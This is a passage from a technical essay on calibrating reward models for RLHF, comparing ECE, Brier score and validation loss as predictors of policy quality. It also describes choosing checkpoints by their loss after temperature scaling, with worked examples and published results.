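ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If the 70-billion-parameter model had an average confidence of 80% on both benchmarks, it would be underconfident by about 15 points on RewardBench and overconfident by about 16 on the human votes. To be calibrated on both, it would have to be about 31 points less confident on the votes than on RewardBench.

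A good reward model should be somewhat less confident on PPE, because the answers there come from 20 strong language models and are often close in quality. But a low ECE on RewardBench doesn't show that a model lowers its confidence enough. Conversely, a model that had correctly learned a three-to-one split of opinion would look underconfident on a benchmark like RewardBench, as it would on majority labels.

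Some models may also have been trained on the test questions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of known contamination. A model that has memorised the test pairs can be accurate, confident and apparently well calibrated on them, even if it is inaccurate or poorly calibrated on other data.

### Which measure predicts the quality of the policy?

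Developers care about these measures mainly because they might predict how good the trained policy will be. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes a direct test of this by Frick and colleagues. They had each of nine reward models pick chosen and rejected answers from 16 samples per prompt, for 8,000 prompts. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, with DPO on each set of picks and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

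Accuracy on the human votes predicted the policies' Arena scores better than any other measure. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to each reward model's weakest prompt categories. They think this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. The RewardBench scores of top reward models, by contrast, correlated negatively with policy quality.

PPE also reports a Brier score, intended to detect overconfidence, that compares the reward model's verdicts with the overall ranking of the 20 language models that wrote the answers. It doesn't measure the calibration of preference probabilities on individual pairs. The most accurate of the nine reward models misranked 33% of the pairs from hard prompts, and each misranked pair adds at least 0.25 to an ordinary Brier score before averaging. Its ordinary Brier score would therefore be at least 0.083, but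 the published figure is 0.07.

The published figures for hard prompts give a correlation with Arena scores of about 0.71 for accuracy and −0.06 for this Brier score. Two reward models shared the best Brier score, but their policies scored 1216 and 1173, the highest result and nearly the lowest. The correlation for accuracy is also imprecise because there are only nine models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The experiment is also weak evidence about calibration in general, because DPO used only the reward models' choices and not the size of their scores. The policies that Peng and colleagues trained have a similar limitation. Those trained with WildReward's scores averaged 62.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 60.4 for those trained with ArmoRM's, but the method used only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers.

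*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, also checks whether accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. It reports a stronger correlation than for other benchmarks.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy, rather than the most accurate ones, on all three tasks they tested: factuality, relevance and completeness. Their experiment bears more directly on when to stop training, because the reward models for each task differed in the number of training steps. The factuality models, for example, were trained for between 2 and 1,256 steps and had accuracies from 64% to 77%. The team used the reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, by reinforcement learning, then scored the results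 with other reward models.

Growing overconfidence could explain this result, since reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure calibration. They compared the average and spread of the rewards and found no consistent pattern. For the smallest T5 model, the reward model that gave the best results had more varied rewards than the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, but less varied rewards on factuality. Chance may also have contributed, since each task had many moderately accurate reward models, and random variation between runs would often lead one of them to outperform the single most accurate one.

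Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a theoretical reason why accuracy isn't enough. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. If the policy mostly gives answers with nearly equal scores, the variance is low and the gradient is close to zero, so the policy hardly learns. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

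(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the policy gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by g, the variance of the scores is g²/4. Shrinking the gap from 1 to 0.1 leaves the ranking unchanged but cuts the variance to a hundredth, which makes the minimum training time about 4.6 times as long. In a simplified setting where each answer has its own adjustable weight, the researchers prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

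Reward variance doesn't measure calibration. A developer could even raise it while making calibration worse, for example by tripling every score, which multiplies the variance by nine. To avoid this, Razin and colleagues normalise the rewards in their experiments, so that variance reflects how well a reward model separates the policy's likely answers and not the scale of its scores. A perfectly calibrated model would still have low variance if people were almost indifferent between those answers.

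In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a reward model with higher variance could produce a better policy than the true reward. The variance depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's usual answers and nearly equal scores to another's. So no ranking of reward models by accuracy or calibration on a fixed set of answers can identify the best one for every policy.

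## Choosing a checkpoint by its loss after recalibration

A developer training a reward model has to choose among its checkpoints. Berta and colleagues propose recalibrating every checkpoint on held-out data and keeping the one with the lowest remaining loss. This avoids rejecting a checkpoint for miscalibration that recalibration would correct.

### Calibration error and refinement error

The rule depends on splitting the loss into calibration error and refinement error, as with the Brier score earlier. Take all the held-out pairs to which a model gives the same probability p, and let f be the observed frequency of the predicted preference. The average cross-entropy loss on these pairs is

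−f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p) = D + H

where

D = f log(f / p) + (1 − f) log((1 − f) / (1 − p))

H = −f log f − (1 − f) log(1 − f)

D is the KL divergence between the observed frequency and the prediction, and it is zero only when p = f. H is the loss the model would have if it predicted f. The average of D over all pairs is the calibration error, measured here in units of loss, whereas ECE is measured in units of probability. The average of H is the refinement error. A similar split exists for every proper loss, meaning one that a forecaster minimises on average by stating the true probability.

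Berta and colleagues prove that the refinement error is also the lowest loss that any function of the model's predictions can reach. The calibration error is how much that best function lowers the loss. A developer can therefore estimate both errors by fitting a recalibration function and comparing the loss before and after. Recalibration cannot lower the refinement error, because it adds no information about the pairs, and a strictly increasing recalibration function leaves the refinement error unchanged.

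Temperature scaling is the simplest choice. In the earlier 200-pair example, the best temperature is 1.84. Dividing the score gaps by it lowers the three confidence levels from 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 to 0.55, 0.68 and 0.83. The loss falls from 0.646 to 0.6074, and ECE falls from 0.0875 to about 0.012. Replacing each level with its exact observed frequency would give a loss of 0.6069, so a single temperature removes nearly all the calibration error.

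The two errors reach their minima at different times. Refinement error falls as long as the model gets better at separating clear pairs from contested ones. Calibration error depends on whether the score gaps are the right size for the model's current ability, and the gaps keep growing after the model fits most of its training pairs. The validation loss is the sum of the two errors. If calibration error starts to rise while refinement error is still falling, the loss reaches its minimum when the two are changing at the same rate. A developer who stops training there gets a model that is somewhat overconfident and has not yet reached its lowest refinement error.

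Berta and colleagues plotted refinement error and validation loss by epoch for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The refinement error reached its minimum at a later epoch than the validation loss did. They trained the network without weight decay to exaggerate the effect, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary training.

### Tests on images and tables

Their main experiments used weight decay. They trained ResNet-18 and a wider network, WideResNet, for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They held out 10% of the training images, used them to choose an epoch by several criteria, and applied temperature scaling to every chosen model. The test losses, averaged over ten runs, were:

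| Network and images | Chosen by lowest validation loss | Chosen by highest accuracy | Chosen by lowest loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

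The last column has the lowest loss, or ties for it, in every row, but the gains over validation loss are a modest 0% to 4%. The result is clearest on CIFAR-100, where the loss fell by about 3% with both networks and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and rose by about half a point on CIFAR-10.

They also tested the rule on tabular data, using gradient-boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, the rule lowered the test loss in most cases, whereas choosing by accuracy often gave a poor loss even after scaling. Choosing by validation loss gave the earliest stopping point on average, while choosing by loss after scaling or by accuracy gave later ones.

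Results on smaller datasets were noisy. The advantage became apparent at about 10,000 examples, which left about 1,600 for validation. *RewardUQ* has roughly 1,000 validation pairs, and a developer with a validation set of that size might see little benefit.

The choice of criterion seems to matter more when labels are noisy. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, had already proposed choosing epochs by their performance after post-hoc corrections such as temperature scaling. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with either the original labels or labels from human annotators, and combined temperature scaling with averaging the weights of all checkpoints up to the chosen epoch. With the original labels, their selection method barely changed the test loss (0.270 versus 0.269). With human labels that were wrong about 17% of the time, it cut the loss from 0.968 to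 0.907 and the error rate from 27.1% to 24.8%.

The lower error rate must come from the weight averaging, because temperature scaling can't change which category a model favours. Ranjan and colleagues found that predictions on mislabelled training images flipped between epochs about twice as often as those on correctly labelled ones, so averaging the weights tends to cancel what the network has memorised from the mislabelled images. Temperature scaling alone made the loss curve follow the error curve. On the noisiest labels, the best temperature rose during training, as the theory of growing score gaps predicts.

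In their experiment closest to reward modelling, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on example conversations. Perplexity got worse between the first and second epochs, but it improved when they averaged the weights and fitted a temperature before measuring it. Reward models may well benefit too, since preference labels are also noisy, but the model in this experiment was trained to write answers, not to compare them.

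### When a single temperature is enough

Berta and colleagues analyse a simple case in which temperature scaling removes the calibration error completely. For preference pairs, let x be the model's internal state for the first answer minus its internal state for the second. Suppose x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ when people prefer the first answer and −μ when they prefer the second, with the same covariance Σ either way. The true log-odds that people prefer the first answer are then w* · x, where w* = 2Σ⁻¹μ.

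A reward model with weights w gives the score gap w · x. Two numbers determine how well it does:

c = √(wᵀΣw)

a = wᵀΣw* / c

The first, c, is the standard deviation of the score gaps among pairs with the same label, which the paper calls the confidence level. The second, a, is the expertise level, which depends on the direction of w but not its length. The model's accuracy is Φ(a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and refinement error depends only on a. Calibration error is zero when c = a, so the right temperature is c/a.

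At 70% accuracy, for example, a is about 1.05. If the model's gaps have a standard deviation of 2.10 among pairs with the same label, dividing the gaps by 2 makes the model perfectly calibrated. Ordinary training doesn't force c and a to be equal when a is highest.

Berta and colleagues studied how far apart the two minima can be in logistic regression with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared norm of the weights. Weakening this penalty is similar to training for longer, as in the theory of early-stopped gradient descent. When there were half as many dimensions as examples and the best possible error rate was 10%, choosing λ by refinement error and then rescaling gave a loss 2% lower than choosing λ by the loss itself. In other cases the gain reached 25%.

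Either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first. When most features are about equally informative, calibration error is usually lowest at a stronger penalty than refinement error, as in the image experiments. When a few informative features are hidden among many poor ones, refinement error tends to reach its minimum first. For a reward model with features like these, selecting by loss after recalibration would give an earlier checkpoint than selecting by validation loss, so the rule doesn't always lead to longer training.

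### Applying the rule to preference pairs

For a reward model, the procedure has five steps:

1. Save checkpoints throughout training, and hold out two sets of labelled pairs.
2. At each checkpoint, score the first set and store the gap g = r(chosen) − r(rejected) for every pair.
3. Find the temperature T that minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−g/T)), and record that minimum.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest recorded loss.
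5. Fit T again for this checkpoint on the second set of pairs, and divide all its scores by the result.

The third step takes almost no computing time because it needs only the stored gaps. The loss is convex in s = 1/T and is lowest where the average of g × (1 − p) is zero, with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−sg)). Berta and colleagues find this point by halving an interval 30 times. If the average gap is zero or negative, no finite temperature is best, and the loss is lowest, at 0.693, when every probability is 0.5. If the model ranks every held-out pair correctly, the best temperature approaches zero, so Berta and colleagues mix in a small share of the uniform prediction to avoid infinite confidence.

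The same validation data was used to choose the epoch and to fit the final temperature. Fitting one number to n pairs makes the average loss look better by only about 1/(2n), or 0.0005 for 1,000 pairs. But the chosen checkpoint probably also does slightly better on the pairs used to select it than it would on new ones. A temperature fitted on those pairs would then be slightly too low, leaving the model slightly overconfident. Fitting the temperature on a second set of pairs avoids this.

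Recalibration formulas for other yes-or-no predictions often add a constant, or intercept, to the scaled score. Berta and colleagues note that their Gaussian result requires one when the classes are unbalanced or not centred on zero. Preference pairs don't need it, because swapping the answers must flip the sign of the gap. With an intercept b, the average loss over both orders of a pair is

½ log(1 + exp(−(sg + b))) + ½ log(1 + exp(−(sg − b)))

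Replacing b with −b leaves this function unchanged, and it is convex, so its minimum is at b = 0. An intercept would distort the fit if the developer always listed the chosen answer first, because every label would be 1 and the loss would fall towards zero as b grew, whatever the scores were. Without an intercept, the order of the answers doesn't affect the fit.

The rule reverses the choice in the earlier example of two checkpoints. The early checkpoint is already calibrated, so its best temperature is 1 and its loss stays at 0.647. The later one has gaps of 2.20 but is right on only 70% of pairs, which calls for a gap of log(0.70 / 0.30), or 0.85. Its best temperature is therefore 2.6, and its loss after scaling is

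0.70 × 0.357 + 0.30 × 1.204 = 0.611

The later checkpoint's original loss of 0.765 consisted of 0.611 refinement error and 0.154 calibration error. After scaling removes the calibration error, the later checkpoint is the better one on both loss and accuracy.

### Four stopping rules compared

The next table adds an untrained model that gives every answer the same score, with ties counted as half correct.

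| | Untrained | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Validation loss | 0.693 | 0.647 | 0.765 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Loss after scaling | 0.693 | 0.647 | 0.611 |

The early checkpoint and the untrained model tie for lowest ECE. The untrained model always predicts 0.5, which counts as perfect calibration when evaluators include both orders of each pair. With real data, random error would give the early checkpoint a small positive ECE, so choosing by lowest ECE would select the untrained model.

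The same problem arises outside reward modelling. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, a benchmark of recalibration methods, point out that replacing all of a classifier's predictions with the overall frequency roughly calibrates it but destroys its ability to tell cases apart. *CalArena* therefore ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trained a language model on a calibration loss alone. Its ECE on four-option questions fell almost to zero, but its accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

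A ceiling on ECE, such as the 0.05 that *RewardUQ* used for choosing training settings, prevents the untrained model from being chosen only if another measure ranks the candidates that pass. The ceiling would also reject the later checkpoint in the table, whose only problem is its scale, so a developer who wants a ceiling should apply it after temperature scaling.

Validation loss is the right criterion if the developer will use the scores as they are. The Brier score may be a compromise for developers who don't want to fit a temperature at every checkpoint, because it penalises confident mistakes less severely. Berta and colleagues found that choosing by Brier score did as well as choosing by loss after scaling on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 (0.154 for both), but not on CIFAR-100 (1.014 against 0.983). In the invented example, the Brier score would still favour the early checkpoint, by 0.228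 to 0.250.

In the table, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy also has the lowest loss after scaling. This has to happen because each checkpoint has the same confidence on every pair, but a real checkpoint's confidence varies from pair to pair. Suppose a third checkpoint is right on 88% of one half of the pairs and 50% of the other half, and its reward gaps reflect the difference. Its accuracy is 69%, one point below the later checkpoint's, but its loss is lower, at 0.530. A developer who chose it would get one extra mistake per 100 pairs but would know which half of the rankings to trust. Best-of-N selection doesn't use that information directly, so accuracy could be the better criterion there. The third checkpoint looks more attractive for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, since it wouldn't push the policy hard on the pairs where it is right only half the time.

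Choosing a checkpoint also differs from deciding when to end a run. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of validation criteria, found that the ranking of criteria differed substantially between the two decisions, and suggests using separate criteria for each. A developer who ends training as soon as validation loss rises may never reach the checkpoint with the lowest loss after scaling. Berta and colleagues avoided this by training for the maximum number of epochs and choosing a checkpoint afterwards. A developer following the one-epoch rule could choose only among checkpoints from a single pass.

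### Errors that one temperature can't fix

Overconfidence often varies between prompts. In the earlier example, a reward model's gaps were right on coding prompts but three times too large on advice prompts. If half the held-out pairs come from each kind of prompt, the best single temperature is about 2.4:

| | Coding confidence | Advice confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.719 |
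| One temperature | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.603 |
| A temperature for each kind | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.582 |

The single temperature removes most of the excess loss, but it leaves the model underconfident by 13 points on coding, where it had been perfectly calibrated. It also makes the refinement error look higher than it is, at 0.603 instead of 0.582. The rule could therefore reject a checkpoint that it would choose if each prompt category had its own temperature. Fitting separate temperatures never changes the ranking of answers to the same prompt, but it requires enough labelled pairs in every category.

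A worse case is a model that gives the same score gap to pairs on which people agree with it at different rates. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.70 on every pair, but people agree with it 90% of the time on coding, which makes up half the pairs, and 50% of the time on advice, which makes up the other half. Its ECE is zero and its best temperature is 1. Its loss is 0.611, while a model that distinguished the two kinds of prompt could reach 0.509. Berta and colleagues call this difference the grouping loss in the appendix to their paper. It is part of the refinement error, so the rule counts it against a checkpoint, but no function of the score gap can remove it.

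More flexible recalibration curves help only in some cases. In nearly 2,000 experiments, *CalArena* found that smooth curves did better than methods that sort predictions into bins, and that methods with many parameters did well only with carefully chosen penalties. The best methods for yes-or-no predictions were mostly small extensions of logistic regression. But no method consistently improved on the original probabilities in one large group of tabular tasks. The benchmark doesn't include language models. Any curve for preference pairs would also have to be symmetric, so that the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1.

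### When the policy's answers change

A temperature fitted on one set of answers may be wrong for another. Suppose the later checkpoint is right on 70% of held-out pairs but only 60% of pairs written by the trained policy. Its temperature, fitted on the held-out pairs, is 2.6. If the gaps stay the same size, its confidence on the policy's pairs is 10 points too high, and the right temperature is 5.4. The gaps may shrink as the answers become more alike, which would correct some of the error.

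Xiao and colleagues provide some evidence on how well a temperature transfers, although they studied policies answering multiple-choice questions rather than reward models. They fitted temperatures on questions from three benchmarks, then measured ECE on other questions from the same benchmarks and on a fourth, Arc-Challenge.

| Policy | Same benchmarks, before → after | New benchmark, before → after |
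|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.022 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 |

For Olmo 2, the temperature removed 57% of the calibration error on familiar benchmarks but only 12% on the new one. The drop was similar for Mistral, but for the other two policies the correction worked at least as well on the new benchmark. A developer would therefore need fresh labels on the policy's own answers to know whether the correction still works. Refitting the temperature during reinforcement learning also rescales the rewards, which changes the effective strength of the KL penalty.

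Even on the familiar benchmarks, temperature scaling left an ECE between 0.060 and 0.113, compared with 0.010 on the image classifier of Guo and colleagues. The wrong scale was apparently not the only cause of these policies' errors.

### A regime where accuracy and calibration conflict

Xiao and colleagues argue that some gains in accuracy are incompatible with good calibration. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Perfect calibration is by definition impossible above this threshold, but a model below it, in what they call the calibratable regime, can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Better architectures and training methods can raise the threshold.

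They tested the idea by fine-tuning the four policies on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. One method trained only on the correct answers. The other also trained on the text of the questions, with a penalty on calibration error. The results for Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B were:

| Version | ECE, same benchmarks | Accuracy, same benchmarks | Accuracy, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| After preference training | 0.195 | 62.3% | 78.1% |
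| Trained on answers | 0.024 | 64.1% | 80.0% |
| Trained on questions and answers, with penalty | 0.090 | 83.4% | 79.9% |

Training on answers improved both accuracy and calibration. Adding the questions raised accuracy by another 19 points on the same benchmarks but almost quadrupled the calibration error, despite the penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy was about 90% and calibration was poor. The other three policies showed the same pattern. But the extra accuracy didn't carry over to the new benchmark, so much of it probably came from learning material specific to the training benchmarks.

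The conflict between accuracy and calibration applies to the network's own probabilities. For preference pairs, a developer with enough data could replace each probability with its observed frequency. This would reduce calibration error to zero and could raise accuracy but not lower it, since the favoured answer would change only where people preferred the other one more than half the time. The conflict therefore affects a reward model with frequent access to new labels less than a policy whose users see its raw confidence. Xiao and colleagues report temperature scaling only for the original policies, so their results don't show how much of the 0.090 a correction after training would remove.

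No published work appears to have tested the rule on reward models. Berta and colleagues suggest that it could be useful for fine-tuning large pretrained models, where training past the lowest validation loss can help, but they didn't try it. Its effect can be roughly estimated for one case in Cheng and colleagues' adversarial experiments, the second pass through the same human pairs. If each model had the same confidence on every pair, the half-point gain in accuracy would lower the loss after scaling by about 0.003, which is less than the standard error of about 0.004 in each model's loss on the 4,700 test pairs. The two checkpoints would therefore have been nearly tied under the rule, whereas choosing by ECE, which more than doubled, would have clearly favoured the first. A proper test would need the stored score gaps from many checkpoints of the same run, and policies trained with the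 checkpoints that each rule selects.
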